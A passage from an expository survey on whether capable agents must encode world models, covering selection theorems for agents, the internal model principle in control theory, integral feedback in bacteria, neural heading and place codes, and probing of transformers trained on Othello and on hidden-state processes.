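Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the worst-case guarantee but also allows random policies. The theorem then requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best attainable probability. Such an agent's choices contain no information about the environment. So the result that an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must encode a good model depends on forbidding random policies, since a coin-tossing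 agent would do better on these goals without a model.

Randomness also makes the recovered model less precise. With P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 25 attempts, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for deterministic agents.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. The goals in the original proof combine a huge number of alternatives, one for every order in which successes and failures could occur. Cifuentes needs only two at a time, such as getting through the door three times in a row or failing once. If the door opens with probability 0.7, three successes in a row have probability 0.34 and one failure has probability 0.30, so a perfect robot chooses the three successes. Four in a row have probability 0.24, so it chooses the failure instead. These two choices place the door's probability of opening between 0.68 and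 0.72. If the failure rate is below one half, the error decreases roughly in proportion to (log N)/N, which for long goals is faster than the general bound of Richens and colleagues.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Richens and colleagues did not settle what an agent must learn about parts of the environment it cannot observe. Cifuentes proved that the result for random policies holds unchanged even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is peculiar, since an agent that cannot tell any states apart would seem unable to demonstrate much knowledge of its surroundings.

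The explanation is that the goals refer to hidden states. A blind robot can flash a light and then move at random. It will eventually push the door 25 times, and the number of times it gets through has the same distribution as for a robot that can see. Because the goals have no deadline, moving at random is as good as anything else after the first choice. As Cifuentes remarks, the robot can achieve such a goal without knowing it has, and it only has to understand the arithmetic that determines which alternative is likelier. Penalising delay might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to observations instead of hidden states, an optimal agent would not always need to know the underlying environment.

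This caveat also applies to the original theorem. The competence both proofs use is mostly the ability to predict frequencies, and the agent reports its predictions through its first action. It isn't very surprising that someone can recover predictions from an agent that reports them well. The theorems would be more impressive if they covered tasks such as delivering parcels, where prediction is only a means to an end.

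Nayebi defines the tasks by what the agent can observe. A test is a sequence of actions and a possible event in the observations that follow, for example "drive to the door, push it, and see the office". The agent bets on whether the event will happen, and the actions are then carried out whichever way it bet. The relevant world model is now a set of probabilities for such tests, given the agent's history. It need not include hidden states, although a belief state is one way to produce these probabilities.

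An agent with low average regret must usually bet correctly when the answer is clear. Suppose that half of all combinations of history and test have a probability of at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. If the average regret is 0.02, the agent can bet on the less likely outcome in at most 6 per cent of those cases.

This is still weaker than knowing the agent's probabilities. An agent that bets on the door opening could put the chance at 60 or 90 per cent, and Nayebi gives an example of two environments with the same best bets but different probabilities. Recovering the probabilities requires offering the agent a choice between betting on the door and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the door to a lottery with a 65 per cent chance, but not to one with a 75 per cent chance, its estimate is probably about 70 per cent. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret,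 the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises that limit to 0.15.

### What memory has to keep apart

An agent that cannot see everything has to remember some of what it saw earlier, and Nayebi calculates how much worse it does if it forgets. Suppose the cleaners now lock the door on half of all mornings, and their trolley is as reliable a sign of this as before. The robot looks round the room and then turns to face a blank wall, so its current view is the same whether or not it saw the trolley. But the probability that the door is unlocked is 0.1 if it saw the trolley and 0.9 if it didn't.

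If the robot's memory is also the same after both histories, it must bet the same way after both. Randomising doesn't help, because any improvement after one history makes it equally worse after the other, so on average it is right half the time. A robot that remembers the trolley is right 90 per cent of the time. The forgetful robot's regret is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. An agent with lower regret must have stored the difference between the histories in some form.

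The theorem constrains memory more strongly when the tasks test the difference more often. If one in a hundred combinations of histories and test involves the trolley in this way, forgetting it adds at least 0.0044 to the average regret. A robot with a total regret of 0.01 might well have forgotten it. An agent can be competent at its tasks without making distinctions they never test, so it is misleading to say that competence requires "a world model" without specifying the competence.

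*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an agent that has to work in several environments without being told which one it is in. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state, and every nearly optimal policy passes through that state. If one policy is close enough to optimal in both environments, its memory when it reaches that state must differ between the two.

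In the accompanying experiment, an agent moves along a corridor to a fork and has to take the upper or the lower arm. In some episodes the controls for up and down are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded only 19 per cent of the time, although choosing an arm at random would have succeeded 50 per cent of the time. The paper attributes this to contradictory training signals, which kept the agent from settling on an arm. An agent with access to a short window of recent steps succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Two agents with recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, succeeded 75 and 78 per cent of the time.

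When the agents first arrived at the fork, a simple classifier could not identify which setting they were in from their internal states. After the agents with memory had tried one arm and come back, it identified the setting correctly at least 97 per cent of the time.

This result fits the idea behind the theorem but doesn't quite test it. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each setting, and that policy would go straight to the correct arm. Nothing in the corridor reveals the setting, so an agent that isn't told the setting cannot come close enough to that standard for the theorem to apply. The difference in memory also appeared only on later visits, which the best policy would never make. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce the required memory when the agent can collect the evidence.

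A second theorem in the same paper is about recovering transition probabilities from an agent's memory. It assumes that the memory is sufficient to estimate the value of a set of special goals, each of which amounts to a prediction about the next state. If the set is rich enough, such a memory already contains most of what the theorem recovers. In the experiment, better performance evidently didn't mean that more of the environment could be recovered. A decoder with access to the memory of one recurrent agent mispredicted 17 per cent of moves at the fork, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common result. The agent with the short window was the most successful of those with memory, but the error for this agent dropped only from 47 to 33 per cent.

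### When two agents must remember the same things

One of Nayebi's corollaries comes closer than the other results to a statement about convergence. Each history has a list of the tests on which one side of the bet is clearly better, with the better side recorded for each. The corollary applies to two agents whose regret on the same tasks approaches zero. It assumes that neither has surplus memory, so each stores histories with the same list in the same way, and that the tasks include a clear test for every pair of histories whose lists differ. Under these assumptions, the two memories agree up to relabelling, which means that each memory state of one agent corresponds to exactly one memory state of the other.

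In the trolley example, one robot might store a 1 if it has seen the trolley and a 0 if it hasn't, while another might store the word "red" if it has. The dictionary would translate 1 as "red" and 0 as whatever the second robot stores when it hasn't seen the trolley. This translation works even if one robot is a recurrent network and the other is a hand-written program.

The result depends heavily on the condition about surplus memory, which Nayebi assumes rather than derives from competence. A robot that also remembers the colour of the carpet has just as little regret. Its memory can still be translated into the simpler robot's, but not the other way round. Evolution and training may favour economical memories because storage takes resources, but showing this would require a separate argument.

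The agreement is also about which histories an agent distinguishes, and relabelling can hide any difference in how it represents them. One memory could be arranged like a floor plan and the other like a scrambled code, and they would be equivalent under the theorem, even though a mechanism that reads the first would be useless for the second. Nayebi presents the corollary as a complement to the Platonic representation hypothesis, the conjecture that trained systems converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The corollary gives a possible reason for agents to converge in what they store, but very little reason to expect the same architecture.

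Nayebi proves that if tasks fall into separate blocks, an agent with low regret must keep the distinctions that each block requires, a property Nayebi calls informational modularity. But a single undivided memory that keeps all the distinctions satisfies the theorem as well as separate modules would, so the theorem does not answer Wentworth's question of why evolved and trained systems so often have separable parts.

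### Knowing what causes what

A transition model predicts the results of the agent's own actions, which is a kind of causal knowledge. But it needn't include the causal relations between features of the environment. Suppose the trolley and the lock always change together, and the robot can move neither of them. The robot can accurately predict the state of both tomorrow without encoding whether the trolley blocks the lock, the lock determines where the cleaners leave the trolley, or the cleaners control both.

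The difference matters if someone else intervenes, for instance by taking the trolley away for repair. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Richens and colleagues combine the two results and conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent could therefore be able to pursue an extremely wide range of goals and still fail when its environment changes in a way it could have predicted with a causal model.

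Neither kind of competence guarantees that an agent knows what would have happened had it acted differently. If the robot took the corridor this morning and met a crowd, its transition model gives the chance that the door works on mornings like this one. Nayebi shows that even a perfect model of this kind does not generally determine how the outcomes of two different actions would have been related on the same occasion.

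### Encoded, but not necessarily used

All of these theorems show only that information is encoded. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The experimenter supplies the procedure for recovering the model, and nothing in the proof requires the agent to carry out a similar procedure.

A lookup table illustrates the difference. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For goals with 25 attempts, a table could list the correct first move for each combination at each of 25 thresholds, which takes 50,000 entries. A routine for getting from one state to another would handle the rest. An agent with this table would perform perfectly on the proof's goals, and the experimenter would recover an accurate model from it. But as with the delivery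 robot's large table of rooms and destinations, no part of it is a model that the agent consults.

The table has 25 times as many entries as there are probabilities to store. A tight memory limit would therefore favour storing the probabilities and calculating the answers, much as it favoured a map in the building with 100 rooms, but the theorems do not include limits of this kind.

Richens and colleagues also raise a difficulty for the stronger standard of a working part. They argue that assuming an agent will respond sensibly when someone alters its model comes close to assuming that it has a causal model, so the reasoning risks being circular. This is a fair objection to using the assumption as a premise in a proof, but it has much less force against an experiment, because a researcher can alter an agent's internal state without assuming what the agent will do next, and may find that the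 alteration has no effect.

Applying the theorems to a particular AI agent also requires showing that it meets their premises, and a high success rate on long tasks is not enough to show this. The theorems' failure rate compares the agent with the best attainable performance, which is usually unknown outside small artificial environments. Success at, say, writing long programs also doesn't show that the agent would choose well between either-or goals with adjustable thresholds. Many real environments also violate the assumption that the agent can always get back to where it was, since a robot that falls down a stairwell, for example, can't make another 24 attempts.

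The theorems also imply that if an environment is too complex or changeable for anyone to learn its dynamics, no agent can be reliably competent at a wide range of long goals there without learning as it goes. Richens and colleagues take this to be a limit on how capable any general agent can become.

They also suggest trying the extraction method on existing agents trained to follow goals written in the same temporal logic, including goals they had not met in training. These agents would be a better test than the model-based ones, particularly if some of them were designed without a world model.

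## Internal models in control systems and living things

The theorems about competence leave open whether an agent uses the model it encodes. An older result in control theory, the internal model principle, concerns the parts inside a controller. Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved it for linear systems in 1976. They showed that a controller can exactly cancel every disturbance in a given class, and keep doing so when the system it controls changes somewhat, only if the controller responds to its own error and contains a mechanism that can generate every disturbance in that class.

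### A heater that tracks the weather

Suppose a room would be at d degrees without heating and a heater adds u degrees, so that its temperature is y = u + d. The target is r. The controller changes its setting according to

du/dt = −k(y − r),

so it turns the heater up while the room is too cold and down while it is too warm. With a target of 20 degrees and d = 12, the setting comes to rest at 8. If the weather then turns colder and d drops to 10, the room is at first 2 degrees too cold. With k = 0.5 per hour, the error shrinks to about 0.27 degrees after four hours and eventually disappears. At rest u = r − d, so you could read the outdoor conditions off the heater's setting, although the controller has no thermometer outside.

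Engineers call this integral control, because u adds up (integrates) all the past errors. When the error is zero, u stays at whatever value it has reached. The controller can therefore generate any constant signal by itself, which is what the principle requires of a controller that cancels constant disturbances.

A simpler controller might heat in proportion to the present error, say u = 9(r − y). With this controller, the room settles at 19.2 degrees when d = 12. A larger multiplier would reduce the error but never remove it. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, traces this contrast to 1930s engineering. Feedback alone can make errors small only by reacting very strongly to them, while feedback with an internal model removes them with moderate reactions.

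Another option is to measure d outdoors and set u = r − d without feedback. This works until the heater changes. If it loses a fifth of its output, the room is at 18.4 degrees on a 12-degree day. The integral controller raises its setting to 10 and gets the room back to 20, but anyone still inferring the outdoor temperature from the setting would get 10 degrees instead of 12. The controller tracks the setting needed to cancel the disturbance, which matches the disturbance only while the heater works as expected.

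The integrator also fails against disturbances outside its class. If d rises steadily at a degrees per hour, the setting is always behind, and the room stays a/k degrees too warm. For a = 1 and k = 0.5, that is 2 degrees. The remedy is a second integrator, w, which also adds up the error and feeds into the first:

du/dt = −k(y − r) + w, dw/dt = −h(y − r),

where h is another positive constant. This controller can come to rest only when y = r and w = −a. Its first integrator now follows the level of the disturbance, and its second stores the rate at which the disturbance is rising. A disturbance that goes up and down in a regular cycle requires an internal oscillator with the same period.

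In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) point out that the integrator is special because it needs no calibration, since "stay constant" has no parameter to get wrong. An oscillator must have exactly the right frequency. If nothing corrects it, one that runs 1 per cent slow is half a cycle out after about 50 cycles. A controller can adjust its oscillator's frequency as it runs, but Sepulchre and colleagues argue from the history of adaptive control that this tends to make controllers less robust. They think this is why integral control succeeded throughout industry while richer internal models have been hard to apply.

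### Why the copy has to be there

Wonham also gives a version of the argument that uses only sets and functions. It assumes that the controller receives a signal only when there is an error, so while regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. But the outside world keeps changing, and the controller has to keep matching it. If the disturbance follows a seven-day cycle, the controller must go through at least seven states of its own in step with it, with no signal indicating the day. Wonham proves that the controller's states then correspond one to one with those of the outside world and follow one another in the same order.

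Some of this correspondence comes from how the theorist describes the world. An explanatory essay, *The Internal Model Principle*, examines Wonham's condition that the controller's sequence of states must eventually reveal which state the whole system started in. If two outside states always lead to the same sequence, the condition fails, but the theorist can restore it by treating them as one state. The "world" in the theorem therefore includes only distinctions that affect the controller's behaviour. The essay distinguishes the mathematical result that two systems have the same form at some level of detail from the decision to call one a model of the other.

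Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, find two of the principle's assumptions strong. One is that the controller runs by itself once the target is reached. A controller that keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees despite random disturbances has to go on reacting to them, so it violates this assumption, as most real controllers presumably do. The other, which they find hard to motivate, is that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Without it, they can still prove that the controller has a model, but of the whole system, including the controller itself, rather than of the environment alone.

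### Integral feedback in bacteria

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it facing in a random direction. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from 2022, Wentworth explains how it finds food this way. At such a small scale, measurements of a sugar gradient are very noisy, so the bacterium follows the concentration over time. It keeps swimming while the concentration is rising and tumbles when it is falling. To do this against any background level, it has to adapt, so that a sudden, lasting increase in sugar should suppress tumbling only for a while.

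Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, tested how much this adaptation depends on exact amounts of the proteins involved. They altered the levels of several, including CheR, an enzyme that attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which they raised to as much as about 50 times its normal level. The bacteria's usual tumbling rate and the time they took to adapt both changed greatly, but after a dose of attractant they still returned to the tumbling rate they had before it.

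Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) explained this result in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis through Integral Feedback Control*. They analysed an earlier model in which CheR adds methyl groups at a steady rate R, while a second enzyme removes them only from active receptors. If removal is proportional to the activity A, the methylation level m obeys

dm/dt = R − bA = −b(A − R/b).

This is the heater's equation with activity in place of temperature and R/b as the target. Attractant lowers the activity and methylation raises it, so m rises until the activity returns to R/b. More CheR raises the target and therefore increases tumbling, but the activity still returns exactly to the target. Yi and colleagues argued that robust adaptation requires integral control in some form. Real receptors have only a few methylation sites, so m cannot rise indefinitely.

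The integrator's inability to cancel steady rises helps the bacterium navigate. While a bacterium swims up a gradient, the concentration keeps increasing, m lags behind, and the activity stays below its target for as long as the climb continues. That persistent error is the signal to keep swimming. A second integrator would remove the error, which would improve regulation but make the bacterium worse at navigating. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* describes a related difference between engineering and biology. Ideally, a car's cruise control prevents a change of slope from affecting the car's speed at all, whereas a cell often needs to respond to a change before returning to normal.

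Sontag assumes that the output responds to sudden changes in the input, along with some technical conditions. This replaces Francis and Wonham's assumption of a separate controller that works even when the rest of the system changes arbitrarily. Their assumption is hard to test in the bacterium, which would have to adapt perfectly even if someone connected the attractant directly to the motor. It is also unclear which part of a cell is the controller. Under Sontag's assumptions, any system that adapts to a class of signals must contain a subsystem that can generate those signals and that receives only the output. Requiring a response to sudden changes rules out the perfectly insulated room, whose constant heater was a trivial "model" under Conant and Ashby's theorem.

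The subsystem may be hard to recognise. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, describe a common circuit in which an input u promotes an output y and also, more slowly, a substance x that inhibits it. With all the constants set to 1, the equations are

dx/dt = u − x, dy/dt = u/x − y.

If the input u doubles from 1 to 2, y rises at first, then returns to 1 as x catches up. The circuit has no apparent feedback from y, but if we define z = y − ln x, the equations give dz/dt = 1 − y, so z integrates the error. Nobody could isolate z in a test tube, because it combines two concentrations. An analyst can correctly describe the circuit either as x following the input or as z accumulating errors.

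A circuit that synthetic biologists have built in *E. coli* is another example, and it uses two molecules. The cell makes one at a constant rate and the other at a rate that follows the output, and the two destroy each other in pairs. The difference between their numbers is the integrator, although neither molecule is an integrator on its own.

Researchers later looked for other networks that can adapt. Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009), in *Defining Network Topologies That Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, used a computer to search 16,038 ways of connecting three enzymes and found 395 that adapted reliably. All of them contained either a suitable feedback loop or a circuit like the one with x and y. Araujo and Liotta (2018), in *The Topological Requirements for Robust Perfect Adaptation in Networks of Any Size*, proved that larger networks that adapt must also be built from two kinds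 of module, one based on feedback and the other on balancing parallel pathways.

This is a good case of convergence. Engineers arrived at the integrator by design and bacteria by evolution, and the theorems explain why both needed it. In *E. coli* the integrator is a working part, though a very small one, since altering the enzymes that control methylation changes behaviour roughly as the equation predicts. Wentworth observes that biologists habitually describe the bacterium as keeping an internal model and making decisions, yet their actual models are systems of equations. They have no general method for inferring goals and beliefs from those equations, and the integrator is an exception only because its equation is so simple.

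### Heading and maps in nervous systems

Neuroscientists use "internal model" more broadly. Bin and colleagues distinguish models of the environment, such as the likely path of a moving target, from models of the animal's own body, which use a copy of a motor command to predict what the animal will sense. The internal model principle applies only to models of the environment. Broucke has applied the principle to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, on the hypothesis that the cerebellum learns to reproduce the disturbances it has to cancel. Most of the evidence for internal models in the brain comes from behaviour, and Bin and colleagues report that researchers have identified the neural mechanisms in only a few cases.

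The fruit fly's sense of direction is one of the clearest examples of a mechanism. A ring of neurons in the centre of its brain has a single patch of strong activity, usually called the bump. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural Dynamics for Landmark Orientation and Angular Path Integration*, recorded from these neurons while flies walked on a ball in front of a screen. As a fly turned, the bump moved round the ring by a corresponding angle. It still did so in the dark, but with gradually increasing errors. The ring therefore adds up the fly's turns, and its state persists when the fly stands still.

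In *Ring Attractor Dynamics in the Drosophila Central Brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) used light to activate neurons elsewhere on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared, as expected if the circuit allows only one heading at a time. In *A Neural Heading Estimate Is Compared with an Internal Goal to Guide Oriented Behavior*, Green, Vijayan and colleagues (2019) tested whether the bump affects behaviour by artificially rotating it while a fly walked in a constant direction. The fly slowed down and turned in the direction that would return the bump to its previous position. The bump therefore helps guide the fly's walking, since changing it alone made the fly correct a deviation that had not happened.

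Unlike the heater's integrator, the ring needs calibration. If it registered every turn as 10 per cent smaller than it was, it would be 36 degrees out after one full circle in the dark. Landmarks can correct such errors when the fly can see them.

Sepulchre and colleagues doubt that animals could generally solve the calibration problem with exact internal copies of outside signals. They cite an experiment where Mainen and Sejnowski stimulated the same neuron 25 times. Under a constant current, only the first few spikes occurred at the same times in every trial, but under a fluctuating current that was identical each time, the timing of the whole sequence was reliable. Sepulchre and colleagues suggest that nervous systems may only need to get the timing of such events right, and can let outside signals trigger them. They acknowledge that no theory of this kind of regulation exists yet. If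 they are right, looking for accurate generators in the brain may often be a mistake.

An animal cannot work out where things are from its heading alone. Edward Tolman proposed in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948) that rats also have a map. He described rats that had learned a roundabout route to food. When experimenters blocked the route and offered 18 alleys in different directions, 36 per cent of the rats took the one that pointed almost directly at where the food had been. This suggests that the rats had a map, but a lamp near the food could also have guided them.

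Better evidence came from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain where John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found cells in 1971 that fire when a rat is in a particular place. *Place Navigation Impaired in Rats with Hippocampal Lesions* (Morris, Garrud and colleagues, 1982) showed that rats with damage there had difficulty swimming to a platform hidden underwater, though they could reach a visible one. This result shows that the hippocampus is necessary for the task, but not that rats use place cells to navigate.

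Two later experiments manipulated the cells more selectively. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to lick for a reward at one position in a virtual corridor. When the experimenters activated a few of the cells for that position while a mouse was elsewhere, it tended to lick as if it had arrived. In *Explicit Memory Creation during Sleep Demonstrates a Causal Role of Place Cells in Navigation*, de Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues (2015) stimulated the brain's reward pathway in sleeping mice whenever a chosen place cell fired. When the mice woke, they headed for the place that cell represented, although they had never received a reward there.

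These experiments show that place cells play a causal role in navigation. They changed either the location the mouse's brain registered or the value it assigned to a place. They did not change any record of how places connect, as erasing the corridor from the delivery robot's map would. Changing such a record would better test whether the animal has a map or only a set of labelled places. Whether animals use such a map to try out routes in advance is a separate question that depends on evidence about search.

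### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

For most systems nobody has done such experiments, and the case for a model depends on interpretation. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always attribute a model to a successful regulator. In its deterministic set-up, the agent acts according to its internal state, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response. The observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set of these combinations is closed, meaning that the system never leaves the set once it is inside.

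A thermostat with two states, on and off, shows how the theorem works. The room warms by one degree each step the heater is on and cools by one degree each step it is off. The thermostat switches on when the room reaches 19 degrees or less and off at 21 or more, and otherwise doesn't change. Suppose the good temperatures are 19 to 21. The system then goes round a closed loop: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, off at 20, and back to on at 19.

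The observer interprets each state of the thermostat as a belief that the temperature is one of those that occur with that state in the loop. "On" means 19 or 20, and "off" means 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20 and heats it by a degree expects 20 or 21. If the sensor then indicates 21 or more, the temperature must be 21, which fits the "off" belief that it is 20 or 21. That belief is vaguer than the evidence allows, but Virgo and colleagues permit the agent to forget. They prove that regulation in the ordinary sense is equivalent to the agent always having consistent beliefs according to which its goal is satisfied.

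The beliefs depend on what the observer decides counts as the agent, what it is trying to do, and how it does it. If the good range is 17 to 23 degrees, the largest closed collection pairs "on" with every temperature from 17 to 22, so the observer now attributes a much less definite belief to the same thermostat in the same state. Virgo and colleagues say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, but they add that the patterns which make an interpretation possible are real.

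Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief is always that the door is in one of the positions in which it stays open. They call this model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change in complicated ways with the evidence. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. For this reason they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that the only sensible way to design a regulator is to start by building a model.

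Baltieri and colleagues connect such beliefs to the internal model principle. They define one system as a model of another if its states are a simplified version of the other's and change in step with them. For example, a twelve-hour clock face models a 24-hour day. When the hand is at three, an observer can attribute to the clock the belief that it is 3 a.m. or 3 p.m., and an hour later the belief that it is 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. They prove that when both systems run by themselves, any such model can be interpreted as Bayesian filtering, the step-by-step updating of beliefs about a changing hidden state.

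It is an unusually poor kind of filtering. The beliefs are lists of possibilities without probabilities, any two are either identical or have no possibilities in common, and observations don't change them. Seeing the trolley raised the delivery robot's belief that the door was locked from 0.1 to 0.5, but no observation can change the clock's beliefs about whether it is morning. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian notion of a model is more general than the control theorist's. So one can redescribe a controller's internal model as a set of beliefs, but it does not follow that a controller which satisfies the principle reasons like a Bayesian.

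### An integrator, a ring and a mixture

The heater's integrator, the fly's ring and AIXI's mixture over environments share more than a name. Each has an internal state that tracks something the agent cannot read directly from its present input, and the agent's behaviour depends on that state. The integrator also resembles a very small version of the mixture, because an agent that considered only the hypothesis of a constant disturbance would have one number left to learn, and the integrator stores that number.

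But the integrator doesn't predict what will follow from the agent's actions, as a world model is supposed to. The sign of k fixes the assumption that a higher setting warms the room. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler controlled by the same setting, the controller would turn the cooler up when the room got too cold, making it colder still. AIXI would give more weight to environments in which a higher setting cools the room, and would lower the setting. The fly's ring is somewhere in between, because it registers how turning changes the fly's heading, but only for this one quantity and, in these experiments, only as the fly turns. Wonham himself says that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence", and leaves learning and problem-solving open.

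The cases also differ in how much the observer contributes. AIXI's mixture is a model by definition, while the doorstop's beliefs come almost entirely from the observer. For the integrator and the ring, the observer supplies the description, but an experimenter can alter the state and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. So far, therefore, the clear common ground between idealised and naturalistic theories is an internal state that tracks something outside the agent. The stronger claim, that agents converge on a model they can use to compare actions they have not taken, needs evidence from systems that handle far more varied tasks than keeping a room warm or walking in a straight line.

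## World models in trained networks

Trained neural networks handle far more varied tasks than heaters or a fly's sense of direction, and researchers can read and change every number inside them. Most of the networks studied for world models are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, moves in a game or turns on a route, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to improve these predictions. The network is given no description of what the tokens stand for, so any model of the process that produced them has to come from training.

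Such a network is mainly a predictor. It has a policy only in the sense that someone can carry out the moves or turns it predicts.

### Reading a variable and changing it

As a network processes a sequence, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In probing, a researcher records the activations for many sequences and trains a small separate program, the probe, to predict a variable from them, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied. If the probe is accurate on new sequences, the network encodes the variable. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, but a nonlinear probe can do further calculation, so it might compute the variable itself from traces of the input. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

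Probing cannot show that the network uses what it encodes. To test that, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activations so that the probe reads a different value, then letting the network finish its calculation. If the output changes to match the new value, the network uses the variable. Intervention still doesn't show how the network computed the variable, or whether it has another way to reach the same answer. Both limitations mattered in the best-known case.

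### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a disc may change colour several times in a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played in each game, with no information about the board, the disc colours or the rules.

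After training, the network's preferred next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorisation does not explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another network on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

A nonlinear probe on the best layer misidentified the contents of 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that board. A table of remembered positions probably could not do this.

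Earlier linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the probes were trained to classify discs as black or white. The network instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, so a disc's label alternates from one turn to the next. With these labels, the accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75 to 99.6 per cent. They could then change a disc in the network's representation of the board just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. In 1,000 test positions, this reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, judged against the legal moves on the altered board.

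The network therefore uses its representation of the board, but its way of calculating the board is untidy. A programmer would probably store the board and update it after every move. A transformer cannot do this in a single pass, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, even for earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board this way would take one layer per move, or 60 layers for the longest game.

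Researchers who examined the network's internal workings in 2024 concluded that it probably combines many local rules. For example, one unit becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. The shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The unit does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

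They also found units that detect particular arrangements of discs that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 of these arrangements, and units in three of the later layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but they had not found one.

Nanda and colleagues had already found that, late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves before it finishes computing the board state. Simpler tests may be enough when few empty squares are left. Altering the network's internal representation of the board still changed the predicted moves at this stage, so the network apparently uses both the board representation and the simpler tests. It has one world state, built from many different kinds of parts, which it occasionally bypasses.

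### The quantity that ideal inference prescribes

The moves of an Othello game fully determine the board. When observations leave the state uncertain, ideal inference requires a belief state, and researchers have tested directly whether networks contain one.

Suppose a stream of binary digits repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts watching partway through and sees "0, 1" can be sure that the random digit is next, followed by a 0. Someone who sees "1, 0" cannot tell whether the 0 was the random digit. Both observers should give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next, but their belief states differ, and so do their predictions for the digit after that.

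A network trained only to predict the next token still benefits from keeping these two cases apart, because it will predict worse later if it discards the difference now. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) therefore expected to find the whole belief state in the activations.

Shai and colleagues' main test used a process with three hidden states and three letters. The correct belief about the hidden state is a set of three probabilities, which one can plot as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. They trained a transformer on the letters and fitted a linear map from its 64 activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which became sharper during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and fitted the map again, every point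 collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure had not created the pattern.

A further test used a sequence in which each pair of random bits is followed by a third bit that is 1 if the two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs only by combining the activations of all the layers. The last layer has to output only the prediction for the next bit, so it can drop distinctions that matter only for later bits. A selection theorem would suggest roughly this pattern, in which information has to be present only where good performance requires it.

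However, the theory doesn't determine how a network encodes the beliefs. A transformer built by hand solves the same task perfectly without encoding them linearly.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a network arrives at these beliefs. Bayes' rule is usually applied to one observation at a time, with each update starting from the result of the last. Attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier tokens, processes those tokens in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues found that in a transformer trained on the three-letter process, attention computes how far each earlier letter would shift the belief on its own, then adds up the shifts, giving older letters less weight.

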